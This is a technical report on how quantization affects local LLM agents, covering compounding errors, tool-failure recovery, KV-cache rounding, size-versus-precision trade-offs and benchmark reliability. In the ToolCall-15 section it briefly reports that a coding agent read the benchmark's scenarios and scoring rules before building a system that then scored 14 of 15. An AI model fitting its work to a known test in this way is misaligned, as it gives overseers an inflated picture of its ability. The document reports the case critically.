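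The formula can also be too pessimistic when errors depend on each other. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps in the half of its tasks that suit it well, and at 96.1% of steps in the other half. The average is still 98%, but the agent finishes 54% of its 50-step tasks instead of 36%, because most of the errors fall in tasks that it would have failed anyway.

The formula also treats every step as equally important, which is badly wrong for many tool calls. In the telecom tests by Jang and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B made about seven calls per conversation at 16 bits, and 19.5% of them named a tool that wasn't on its list. At 4 bits it made about nine calls, and 38.3% of them had the same error. If each such call had ruined the task, the model would have finished about 21% of its tasks at 16 bits and 1% at 4 bits. It actually finished 67% and 65%, because those calls changed nothing and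 the benchmark's error limit allowed several of them.

Finally, the version with repairs assumes that the agent can notice an error and undo it. A coding agent often can, using tests and version control. In tests by Mehboob and colleagues, the AWQ version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved problems only when it ran its code. An agent that summarises documents has no such check, and no agent can take back an email it has sent.

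Users can make errors easier to undo by splitting a task into parts, testing the work after each part, and keeping a saved copy to return to. If the 50-step task with a 98% success rate per step is split into five parts of ten steps, each part succeeds 82% of the time on the first attempt and 97% of the time if the agent may try twice. With two attempts allowed per part, the whole task succeeds 84% of the time, up from 36%. This assumes that the tests catch every failure and that a second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first.

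### Recovering from a failed tool

If quantization made an agent worse at repairing errors, the agent would do worse on long tasks even if it made no more errors than before. Hu examined one simple kind of repair in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*. The tests ran Q8_0 and Q4_K_M files of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp, a setup close to what people run at home.

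Each of the 20 tasks asked for the amount due on an order. The agent had to look up the order, the customer, the discount and, in half the tasks, a shipping fee. Hu first ran every task normally. If the model passed, Hu reran the task once for each necessary call, making that call fail once. The agent could recover by repeating the call.

Hu did this with five sets of instructions. The table shows the 8-bit model's success rate minus the 4-bit model's, in percentage points. "Shared tasks" are those that both versions passed without a fault. "All tasks" counts a task as failed if the model couldn't pass it even without a fault.

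| Instructions | Llama, shared tasks | Llama, all tasks | Qwen, shared tasks | Qwen, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with an example and a rule to retry | +20.2 | +27.5 | +8.3 | +33.3 |
| Prose, version 1 | +3.9 | +5.0 | −3.3 | −1.7 |
| Prose, version 2 | +4.4 | +6.7 | −10.0 | −8.3 |
| Numbered rules | +4.2 | +4.2 | −50.0 | −28.3 |
| Terse commands | 0 | +28.3 | +35.0 | +17.5 |

Qwen's 4-bit model did far better than its 8-bit model when the instructions were numbered rules, but far worse when they were terse commands. Both results come from the same ten tasks, and neither is likely to be due to chance. Someone who tested only one set of instructions could have confidently concluded that either model was better.

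The scoring rule can reverse the result too. With terse commands, the 8-bit Llama often submitted a calculation such as `200.0 * 0.5` instead of the answer, and the harness evaluated it. This happened in 30 of its 38 successful recoveries, but in only 3 of the 4-bit model's 20. When Hu rescored the same logs under a rule that rejected calculations and badly formatted replies, the 8-bit model went from leading by 28.3 points to trailing by 15.0.

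The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. Under the original scoring, the 8-bit Llama passed 19 tasks without a fault and the 4-bit one passed 10. If each model is scored only on the tasks it passed, the 4-bit model leads by 17.5 points, but its score leaves out the ten tasks it failed.

The wording of the instructions often mattered more than the precision. The 8-bit Qwen model recovered 90% of the time with one of the prose versions and 43% with numbered rules. With 98% success per step, the compounding formula predicts that a model with these recovery rates would finish 90% and 56% of 50-step tasks, respectively.

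At 3 bits, Llama failed to recover from any of 32 faults with that same prose version. In 31 of them, it reported a temporary error as a permanent failure of the tool. With the detailed instructions, it recovered 78% of the time on nine of the same tasks. Only the detailed version included a rule to try several times before giving up. A rule like that is worth adding to a local agent's instructions, although Hu didn't test it on its own.

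These results come from small, older models on tasks from two templates. A temporary tool failure is also about the easiest error to repair, because the tool reports it and the agent can fix it by repeating the same action, whereas an agent that misreads a file gets no error message.

### Which tasks suffer most

In *QuantClaw*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of work, running six models in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, on 104 tasks of 24 types, six times each. They compared each model's usual precision (8 bits for GLM-5 and 16 for the others) with NVIDIA's 4-bit NVFP4 format. The scores below are out of 100, and the times are averages per task.

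| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score, usual | Score, 4-bit | Seconds, usual | Seconds, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 42.7 | 41.1 | 17 | 17 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 | 63.7 | 60.3 | 72 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 66.9 | 65.5 | 60 | 55 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 45 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 70.5 | 69.4 | 62 | 42 |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 69 | 88 |

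The three models small enough for a home machine lost between 1.4 and 3.4 points, and the three large ones lost about one point or nothing. The researchers conclude that the loss shrinks with size according to a power law, but six models are too few to establish that. The 30-billion-parameter model also lost more than the 9-billion one, and two models improved, which a power law for the loss can't describe.

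Performance fell most on coding, terminal commands, compliance and safety-critical decisions. It held steady or improved on research, comprehension, retrieval and analysis, and changed little on rewriting and content generation. This fits the idea that some steps matter more than others, since one wrong character can break a command but a summary can be worded in many ways and still be right. However, the 104 tasks covered 24 types, or about four tasks per type, so the ranking of any one type could be due to chance.

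Zhang and colleagues then built a router, a program that classifies each request and sends it to a high- or low-precision copy of the same model. They tested it on PinchBench, a different set of agent tasks, with another 4-bit format. On one version of PinchBench, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 81.3 at 16 bits, 78.7 at 4 bits and 84.1 with the router. On a later version, the router and the 16-bit model both scored 77.0, and the 4-bit model scored 73.9.

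With GLM-5, the router scored 85.6 on the later version, compared with 83.5 for the 8-bit model, and took 16% less time. The reported 21% cost saving is less certain, because the researchers assumed 4-bit tokens were 15% cheaper. That discount alone can't produce a 21% saving, so the routed runs must also have used fewer tokens.

A router is less practical at home, since few graphics cards can hold two copies of a model. Someone with enough disk space could keep a 4-bit copy for reading and research and an 8-bit copy for terminal work, and load whichever the job needs.

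### When faster steps make a slower task

A quantized model writes each token faster, but the task takes longer if mistakes force the agent to write many more tokens. *Towards Efficient Agents* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "quantization trap" and reports the following figures for a research agent at 16 and 8 bits.

| | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 42.5 | 61.6 |
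| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 61.7% |
| Seconds of ordinary work | 45 | 30 |
| Seconds recovering from errors | 5 | 55 |
| Total seconds | 50 | 85 |

The 8-bit agent was 45% faster per token but made 3.5 times as many retries, so the average task took 70% longer. The researchers attribute the extra retries to errors in calculations and in JSON.

These numbers deserve little weight. Lin and colleagues don't state the model, the number of tasks or the hardware used. The 88.2% score is on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, and is higher than any score known for it even a year later. A drop of 26 points at 8 bits also conflicts with tests of other models, in which 8-bit versions did about as well as the originals.

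The mechanism is still plausible. A quantized model that writes s times as fast takes longer only if it writes more than s times as many tokens. An 8-bit model that is 1.45 times as fast loses its speed advantage once it writes 45% more. The margin is much wider on a home machine at 4 bits. A dense 27-billion-parameter model then reads 17 gigabytes per token instead of 54, so it could write about three times as much before it became slower than the original, which most home machines couldn't hold anyway.

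A task can take longer without more retries. In Zhang and colleagues' results, MiniMax-M2.5 took 32% longer at 4 bits but must have used slightly fewer tokens, because its estimated cost fell by 25% while the assumed price per token fell by only 20%. The extra time probably came from the serving software. By the same calculation, GLM-4.7-Flash used about 17% more tokens at 4 bits but took almost the same time.

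Rounding outside the weights can also make a model write more. Hybrid models such as Qwen 3.8 27B keep a fixed-size record of the context in most of their layers, and the runtime updates it with every token. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) compared storing such records at 32 bits and at 16 bits on 175 programming problems, with two attempts at each. With the 16-bit record, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote answers about 37% longer, and the number of its 350 attempts that hit the length limit rose from 36 to 162. For Qwen3.5-9B, that number rose from 169 to 233. Most of the answers that hit the limit weren't stuck in an exact loop, so a check for repeated text would not have caught them.

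### Accuracy late in a long context

Long tasks also fill the context, and models use tools less well when the context is long. *ToolHaystack* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 leading models on conversations that mixed several tasks with distracting material. The models did well in ordinary multi-turn tests but often struggled in these conversations. If an agent gets worse after hours of work, the cause may therefore be the long context rather than quantization.

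The most relevant test for home users, summarised in AI-Radar's *Optimizing On-Premise LLMs*, ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in llama.cpp. The tester used eight quantized files of the model, from 13.2 to 29.3 gigabytes, with the KV cache at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and tested each combination with a context of about 5,000 tokens and again with another 122,000 tokens added. The tests took 144 runs and about 300 hours of graphics-card time.

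The benchmark was tool-eval-bench, which gives a model simulated tools that return realistic, cluttered results. According to *Introducing Tool Eval Bench CLI*, its author's announcement, it had 63 scenarios, including tests of chains of several calls, recovery from errors and resistance to malicious instructions. A model earns zero, one or two points on each scenario, and the program converts the points to a total out of 100.

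The added 122,000 tokens lowered the score by almost 10 points on average. Cache precision mattered much less. The 8-bit cache did as well as the 16-bit one, and the 4-bit cache did slightly worse. All eight files were quantized, so the test can't show whether the original model would have lost fewer points.

File size was a poor guide to quality. The best file overall, which also performed best with the long context, was 18.0 gigabytes, and the worst was 18.3. ByteShape uploaded both and had tuned one for graphics cards and the other for ordinary processors. AI-Radar warns that individual scores were noisy.

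### Rounding the KV cache

An agent's cache holds its instructions, tool descriptions, files and plans, and *UltraQuant* (2026) points out that a compressed cache has to preserve all of them over many turns. The tool-eval-bench runs suggest that 8 bits are enough. Researchers have also compressed caches to about 2 bits, where the rounding method matters a great deal.

*WUSH-KV* (2026) tested a 2-bit cache with Qwen3-8B on a search for facts hidden in long texts. Accuracy was 97% at 4,000 tokens, close to the 16-bit result, but fell to 81% at 16,000 and 57% at 128,000. Part of that decline may come from the model, which supports only about 32,000 tokens without an extension. *D-Quant* (2026) tested a 2.26-bit cache with the same model on a related benchmark, where it averaged 86.5% over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, compared with 87.3% at 16 bits. Most of the other low-bit methods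 in that comparison did reasonably well on short contexts but got worse quickly on long ones, so a bad cache format can look safe in a short test.

*SemKV* (2026) gives some of the best evidence that small errors build up through the text. In conversations of several turns, caches of 2.3 to 2.8 bits caused a small loss of quality that was too consistent to be chance. The loss was greatest when the user asked the model to expand on its earlier answers, and it didn't depend on how many tokens the model had written. The likely explanation is that each answer was slightly worse and later answers built on it. An agent also builds on its earlier work, but this test had no tools and used far fewer bits than most people would at home.

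### Errors in reading and errors in writing

Rounding arguably does more harm when a model writes than when it reads. It can make the keys and values the model stores while reading a prompt less accurate, but the prompt's text stays the same. When the model writes, rounding can change a token, and every later token then depends on the changed one. A single wrong token could make a tool call invalid or an edit faulty.

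Attention may also reduce the effect of reading errors. In one 128,000-token context, *Mix-Quant* found that the 4,096 tokens with the most attention received 96% of the total, so errors in the remaining tokens should have little effect on the output.

*Mix-Quant* uses 4-bit weights and activations to read the prompt and the 16-bit model to generate the output. This made reading the prompt two to three times faster on an RTX 5090. On three agent benchmarks covering tool calls, memory and customer service, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77.3 at 16 bits, 70.4 at 4 bits throughout and 74.7 with the mixed method. Gemma 4 31B lost little in either case, scoring 77.6, 76.2 and 77.1 in the same order.

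The researchers also tried the reverse with two of the models, reading at 16 bits and writing at 4. The table shows averages over the three agent benchmarks and two long-context ones.

| Parts done at 4 bits | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.8 | 40.4 |
| Reading only | 60.2 | 38.3 |
| Writing only | 59.9 | 36.7 |
| Both | 53.3 | 33.6 |

Writing at 4 bits harmed Gemma only slightly more than reading at 4 bits. This is weaker support for the theory than the paper's main results suggest. But agents read many times more tokens than they write, so each token written at 4 bits must do more damage on average than each token read. Gemma lost 10.5 points when it did both at 4 bits, more than the two separate losses combined. The last figure for Qwen3-8B may be too low, because the paper gives two different scores for one of the benchmarks, and the higher one would raise the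 average to 35.2.

The method is of little use on a laptop because it needs both the 16-bit and the 4-bit weights. The usual 4-bit files round only the weights, so their losses may be smaller than these.

### The claim that quantized agents drift

People often say that quantized agents "drift" after many calls, which is a stronger claim than saying that their errors compound. An agent with a constant 1% failure rate per step will fail long tasks more often than short ones. Drift would mean that the failure rate per step rises as the task goes on, and that it rises faster in the quantized model than in the unquantized one.

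Roo Code's *Quantization Degrades Quality Over Long Agent Loops* (2025), a blog post from the maker of a coding agent, gives a typical version of the claim that errors add up over a long task. It says outputs start to drift "somewhere around tool call 150", and its table lists visible degradation in quantized models after 50 calls and significant drift after 150. The only measurement behind this comes from one tester, who scored Qwen 3 Coder about 8% higher on Alibaba's own service than on a faster provider's.

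That comparison doesn't show drift, because it gives one overall score for each service, not separate scores for early and late calls. It may not show an effect of quantization either, since two services can also differ in their chat templates, parsers and settings. Kimi K2 lost most of its valid tool calls on vLLM because of bugs in components like these.

A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B optimizations on single Spark* describes something closer to drift. After a day of coding with two models, the user reported that an 8-bit model with 35 billion parameters got much worse at about 130,000 tokens. A 122-billion-parameter model handled long tasks better, although parts of it were more heavily quantized. The user acknowledges having no benchmark. If that impression is right, the model's size may have mattered more than its precision.

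Results on DeepSWE are better evidence that low precision can hurt long tasks. Kim reports that existing quantized versions of Qwen 3.8 27B at 3 bits or below solved at most 72% as many tasks as the 16-bit model, even though one of these versions scored within a point of the 16-bit model on a mathematics competition. Versions near 4 bits kept most of the 16-bit model's performance.

Compounding alone could produce a gap of that size. An extra 0.22% chance of failure on each call would cut success over 150 calls to 72% of its former level (0.9978¹⁵⁰ = 0.72). A short test would almost certainly miss such a small difference. However, Kim's own 3-bit and 2.5-bit files matched the 16-bit model. They were made with a rounding process that concentrated on the tokens an agent writes and ignored errors in predicting the tool results it reads.

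To show drift, someone would have to run the same long tasks at both precisions and compare the failure rates early and late in each run. Neither Roo Code nor Kim reports such a comparison.

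## Model size, precision and the distance from the strongest models

Someone choosing a model for a graphics card has a fixed amount of memory and two ways to spend it. They can run a larger model with fewer bits per parameter, or a smaller one with more. Turning the earlier memory sum around gives the choices:

parameters (in billions) = memory in gigabytes × 8 ÷ bits per parameter

| Memory for weights | 16 bits | 8.5 bits (Q8_0) | 4.9 bits (Q4_K_M) | 1.76 bits (ternary) |
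|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GB | 3 billion | 5.6 billion | 10 billion | 27 billion |
| 17 GB | 8.5 billion | 16 billion | 28 billion | 77 billion |

Two dense models with the same file size generate text at about the same speed, but the one with more parameters processes prompts more slowly. A 27-billion-parameter model takes roughly three times as long to process a prompt as a 9-billion-parameter model, whatever its precision.

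### Which choice does better

Some experiments in earlier sections happen to include pairs of models that need similar amounts of memory. The sizes below are estimates based on parameter count and file type.

| Memory | Test | Smaller model, more bits | Larger model, fewer bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 GB | Prejzner's weather tasks (of 67) | Bielik-Minitron-7B, Q4_K_M: 34 | Bielik-11B, Q2_K: 3 |
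| 5.5 GB | Prejzner's weather tasks (of 67) | Bielik-Minitron-7B, Q6_K: 31 | Bielik-11B, Q3_K_M: 48 |
| 18 GB | Telecom support, Jang and colleagues (%) | Qwen 3.5 9B, 16-bit: 91.6 | Qwen 3.5 27B, 4-bit: 96.3 |
| 18 to 20 GB | OpenClaw tasks, Zhang and colleagues (of 100) | Qwen3.5-9B, 16-bit: 42.7 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 4-bit: 65.5 |

The larger model won every comparison except the one at 2 bits, where it lost badly. The telecom result is weak evidence because the 9-billion-parameter model scored 95.2% in its 4-bit version, which left the larger model little room to do better. The gap on the OpenClaw tasks is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

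For ordinary files, the best choice is the largest model that fits in memory at about 4 bits with room for context. Using 3 bits to fit a still larger model is risky but sometimes gives better results, while using 2 bits usually cancels the benefit of the extra parameters.

### Bonsai: 27 billion parameters in 6 gigabytes

The last column of the first table is the exception to that advice. *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* (PrismML, 24 November 2026) presents a version of Qwen 3.8 27B whose weights are each −1, 0 or 1 multiplied by a scale. Cornelißen reports in *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (2026) that each group of 128 weights shares one scale and that the model shrinks from 53.8 gigabytes to 5.93.

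All the scores in this table are PrismML's own. Bonsai 2 is the version it released in September.

| Benchmark | Qwen 3.8 27B, full precision | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest problems) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| BigCodeBench (short programs) | 61.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| τ³-Bench (customer service) | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
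| SWE-bench Verified (real bugs) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 30.1 | 0 | 27.0 |

In the Bonsai 2 column, the single-turn score did not predict performance on agent tasks. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* advertised 98.2% of the original model's benchmark performance, and Bonsai 2 did keep 96% on contest problems, but it solved no DeepSWE tasks. PrismML now acknowledges that the model thought excessively and got stuck in repetitive loops.

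Bonsai 2.5 has the same format, size and base model as Bonsai 2. According to Cornelißen, only the later training changed. PrismML worked on how the model interprets tool results, changes course after a failed step and keeps to its goal. The DeepSWE score rose from 0 to 27 without extra bits, so a shortage of bits can't fully explain the earlier score of 0.

### Why training makes such coarse weights usable

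An ordinary 2-bit file is made by rounding a finished model's weights to nearby values. Suppose a layer has two weights of 0.4 that nearly always receive the same input, and the closest available values are 0 and 0.9. Both weights round to 0, so for inputs of 1, the layer's output falls from 0.8 to 0.

A better choice is to set one weight to 1 and leave the other at 0. The output is then 0.9, only 0.1 too high, although one weight is now further from its original value. Rounding each weight to the nearest value can't produce this result, but training can, because it adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the model's output.

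Developers usually do this by keeping a precise copy of the weights during training. At every step they round the copy, run the rounded model, measure its error and adjust the precise copy. A weight near a rounding boundary rounds to a different value when that improves the output. Unlike GPTQ, which corrects errors one layer at a time, training can correct them across the whole model. It can also include long agent sessions, where a compressed model would otherwise go wrong. PrismML's exact method may differ.

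Bonsai 2.5 received additional training in multi-step tool use after compression, while the Qwen model beside it in PrismML's table is the original release. The same training might also have raised the original's scores, so the difference between the two columns does not isolate the effect of compression.

### What a buyer with a small card gets

Independent results for Bonsai are scarce. Bartlett (2026), in *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*, compared Bonsai 2, the September version, with an ordinary 4-bit file. Bonsai 2 generated text 1.8 times as fast. But on 47 routing items, which required filling in several fields, it got 12 right and the 4-bit file got 19. Every item it lost had an error in the same field. In an agent, such an error would produce a well-formed call with a wrong argument. Cornelißen describes the first community tests of Bonsai 2.5 as mixed.

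The file Bartlett loaded took up 7.2 gigabytes, more than the advertised 5.9. We would expect that size if the runtime stores each ternary weight in 2 whole bits and adds a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights (27 billion × 2.125 ÷ 8 = 7.2 gigabytes). This leaves almost no room for context on an 8-gigabyte card. A 12-gigabyte card, with 2 gigabytes set aside for the runtime and the screen, would fit about 43,000 tokens of 16-bit cache, enough for small agent jobs.

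The obvious alternative for that amount of memory is a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes about 5.5 gigabytes. PrismML's table doesn't include one. Ornith (2026), another developer of open models, reports that its 9-billion-parameter model clearly beats Gemma 4 31B, which scored 43.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Ornith's tests. Ornith's model could therefore be competitive with Bonsai 2.5, but the two companies ran separate tests, so their results don't show which model is better.

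### Size and tool calling

Results from ToolCall-15, a popular test, seem to show that more parameters can make tool use worse. Its creator, known as stevibe, wrote 15 scenarios, three each for choosing a tool, filling in its arguments, chaining calls, avoiding needless calls and recovering from errors. In every scenario, the model has access to 12 tools with simulated results, and the runtime always picks the most likely token.

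Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Qwen3.5-27B Outperforms the 397B Model in Tool Calling*, gives these results for the Qwen3.5 family:

| Model | Scenarios passed, of 15 |
|---|---|
| 27B (dense) | 15 |
| 35B (mixture of experts) | 13 |
| 122B (mixture of experts) | 14 |
| 397B (mixture of experts) | 13 |
| Small models, up to 14B | Many timeouts and endless loops |

In one scenario, the models had to search for Iceland's population and calculate 2% of it. The 27B model used the number from the search. The larger models also found that number but used a rounded one in the calculation.

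*Local LLM Tool Calling Benchmark* attributes this to large models relying on their own knowledge over a tool's output, and to competition among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It provides no measurements to support either explanation. The two accounts also give different figures for the search result, 372,520 and 393,000, although the benchmark's simulated tools should always return the same number.

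Old Zhang's AI Learning also reports scores for the 27B model at different precisions. The 8-bit and 6-bit files passed all 15 scenarios, the 5-, 4- and 3-bit files passed 14, and the 2-bit file passed 13. Unlike the 2-bit files in Prejzner's tests, this one didn't collapse, perhaps because the model is larger and the uploader kept some parts at higher precision. It also did much better than the small models, though it needs little more memory than a 9-billion-parameter model at 8 bits.

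### What 15 scenarios can show

A test of fifteen scenarios can separate a model that uses tools from one that loops until it times out, but it is too small to rank models that pass nearly all of them. A model that passes 90% of such scenarios in the long run will still get a perfect 15 about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21).

The 27B model passed all 15 of its attempts, and the 397B model failed two of its 15. If those two failures had fallen at random among the 30 attempts, both would have landed on the same model 48% of the time, because once the first has landed, 14 of the 29 remaining attempts belong to the same model. The 27B model's better result could easily be chance, and so could the one-point differences between precisions.

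Small changes to the software can also move a score by that much. In *Qwen3.5 Tool Calling finally fixed (possibly)*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user ran a similar set of 15 scenarios with and without a change to the chat template. Qwen 3.6 27B dropped from 100% to 93%, a difference of one scenario. Another model scored 80% and 83%, but failed different scenarios each time.

It is also easy to tune a system to a public set of 15 tasks. The tool-calling documentation for PAW, a system for building small language functions, reports that ten such functions running on a 0.6-billion-parameter model passed 14 of the 15 scenarios. It adds that the coding agent that built the system had first read the scenarios and scoring rules, so it doesn't present the score as a general measure of accuracy.

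Longer tests give lower scores and a different order. *Multi-Turn Tool Loop* (2026) tested 4-bit models on 26 scenarios, three times each, in llama.cpp on an RTX 5090. Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the perfect 15, passed 72% of its runs, Qwen3.6-27B passed 77% and Gemma 4 31B passed 71%. These scores are too close to rank the three models. The Qwen models recovered well from errors, but Qwen3.5 passed only 40% of the runs in which its next step depended on a condition. In another NVIDIA forum thread, *Fastest Qwen 3.5 122B Int4 recipe on DGX Spark*, a user reports that the 122B model beat everything else that fits on one or two DGX Sparks, including Qwen 3.6 27B, on the hard setting of a tool benchmark.

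### Size and long tasks

Scores follow model size more clearly on long tasks. Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete a job on the command line. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* lists Qwen3.5-397B at 52.5% on version 2.0 and the 122B model at 49.4%, with lower scores for models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. The 397B model leads its family here, although it did not on ToolCall-15.

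Comparing models of different sizes that were trained in the same way is a fairer test of the effect of size. Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, did this with Tmax, a training recipe for command-line agents. According to *Don't Just Look at 42.7%* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter version scored 27.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the 27-billion version scored 42.7%. Ornith reports a similar gap on version 2.1, where its 35-billion-parameter model scored 68.5 and its 397-billion model scored 86.1.

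With better training, a small model can match a much larger one from the previous generation. Alibaba Cloud says that Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-397B on every major coding benchmark, scoring 77.2 against 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Willison notes that the older model takes up 807 gigabytes and the newer one 55.6. Large models also improve, so the models that people can run on a 24-gigabyte card catch up with the previous generation's large models but remain behind the current ones.

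The next table compares models that fit on a home machine (the first five rows) with much larger ones. Developers published all these scores, and their test set-ups differ.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.0 | 42.2 | Qwen |
| DaisyRose-27B | 75.5 | 46.2 | RadixArk |
| Ornith-1.5-35B | 68.5 | | Ornith |
| Bonsai 2.5 27B | 60.1 | 27.0 | PrismML |
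| Gemma 4 31B | 43.4 | | Ornith |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.6 | 56.6 | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.6 | 59.0 | Qwen |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.6 | 70.0 | Qwen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 73.0 | Qwen |

RadixArk, a company that makes software for training and serving models, released DaisyRose-27B, a version of Qwen 3.8 27B with further training. DaisyRose-27B shows how much a model of this size could still be improved.

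The best home models score 13 to 16 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 30 points below it on DeepSWE. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the gap is probably wider now.

### The gap widens on harder tests

Until this autumn, some overall scores made the distance from the strongest models look negligible. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) noted in August that the model, which he called "truly astonishing", had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. It was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. The index combines several benchmarks into one number and comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently.

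The same model now scores 20 because Artificial Analysis made the index harder. Version 5.0.2 combines nine benchmarks, most of them long agent tasks or expert questions. A score of 20 is still well above the median of 11 for comparable models. But the old and new scores can't be compared, so the August tie is now only weak evidence of how close the model is to the frontier.

Terminal-Bench became harder in the same way. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 73.0% on version 2.1 and 5.6% on version 4.1. Among the hosted models that Terminal-Bench lists for version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% of the 74 tasks, Claude Fable 5 33.8%, Luna 14.3% and GLM-5.2 5.1%.

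GLM-5.2 is a useful stand-in for Qwen 3.8 27B, since it scored only one point higher on the August index. According to Ornith, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, only six points below GPT-5.6 Sol, but on version 3.0 Sol solved almost seven times as many tasks as GLM-5.2. Scores differ just as sharply on Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the nine benchmarks in the new index, where Claude Opus 5 completed 30.0% of the tasks and Luna 3.3%.

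The compounding formula partly explains this pattern. A model that gets 99% of its steps right finishes 82% of 20-step tasks, while one that gets 99.7% right finishes 94%. On 300-step tasks, they finish 5% and 41%. Harder tasks also need more knowledge, which the formula leaves out.

### What more training added

RadixArk trained DaisyRose on about 1,200 long tasks, each chosen to expose a mistake the original Qwen model makes. An attempt could last an hour and a half, with more than 100 tool calls and more than 256,000 tokens of output. Training took 18 days on 144 NVIDIA H200 server chips. The model's score rose from 5.6% to 12.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, but by only 2.5 points on version 2.1.

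So the number of parameters was not the only limit, and anyone who downloads the new weights gets the improvement without needing more memory. According to Le Fil IA's *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres* (2026), RadixArk reported the better of its 16-bit and 8-bit runs, which makes the model look slightly better than it is. The best open model in the company's comparison, with 309 billion parameters, scored 16.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

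### Hosted scores and a laptop's results

Most of these scores don't come from a laptop. Artificial Analysis measures Qwen 3.8 27B through hosted services such as Alibaba Cloud, CoreWeave and Crusoe. These services have enough memory for the model's whole context window and don't need a 4-bit file, so a home user's results can differ.

Each task in the index takes the model 28.8 minutes at 64 tokens per second, or about 110,000 tokens. At the 15 to 30 tokens per second that Willison got at home, generating that many tokens would take one to two hours, plus the time to read prompts.

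Many people would turn the reasoning down to save time, which lowers the score. Artificial Analysis gives the model 20 at its highest reasoning effort, 18 at medium, 16 at low and 10 with reasoning off. In *Bench maxed*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user objected to the highest setting being the default and warned others not to be fooled by Qwen's table. The scores in the table are real, but they come from a setting that is too slow for some home users.

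The model file and the harness also affect scores. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) describes a run of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a 4-bit Qwen3.6 27B in llama.cpp and the Pi harness. The model passed 38 of the 89 tasks (43%), while the published score for Qwen3.6 27B is 59.3%. The difference could come from the 4-bit weights, the harness or the time limits, and a single run can't separate their effects.

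A harness can also raise a score. Sukhareva (2026), in *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM*, reports that a researcher got Qwen3.6-27B to 90.0 on SWE-bench Verified by running it in Claude Code, which Sukhareva calls "harness-maxxing". That is 13 points above Alibaba's own figure for the model, and also above Claude Sonnet 4.6's published score of 79.6. This compares a small model in a carefully chosen harness with a hosted model's standard result, so it doesn't show that the small model is better.

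On short tasks, 4-bit models can score close to the strongest models. SvelteBench tests whether models can write small components for Svelte, a framework for building web pages. Local 4-bit versions of Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B each scored 93.3%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. But 31 models scored 100%, including older and smaller Claude models, so the test is too easy to rank the best ones. The hosted version of Gemma 4 31B was one of those 31, which hints that the local version is slightly less accurate. The local Qwen model took more than nine minutes per answer.

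### How many months behind

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on one gaming card match the strongest models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out.

Epoch first worked out the largest model with 4-bit weights that each card could hold, leaving room for a context of 8,000 tokens and some working memory. The limits were 28 billion parameters for the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. Epoch then collected scores for the best models under those limits and for the best models of any size, fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time, and measured the average distance between the lines.

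| Measure | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 |

Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The table supports this suspicion, since the lag was longest on LM Arena. People there judge answers to their own questions, so developers have no fixed list to prepare for.

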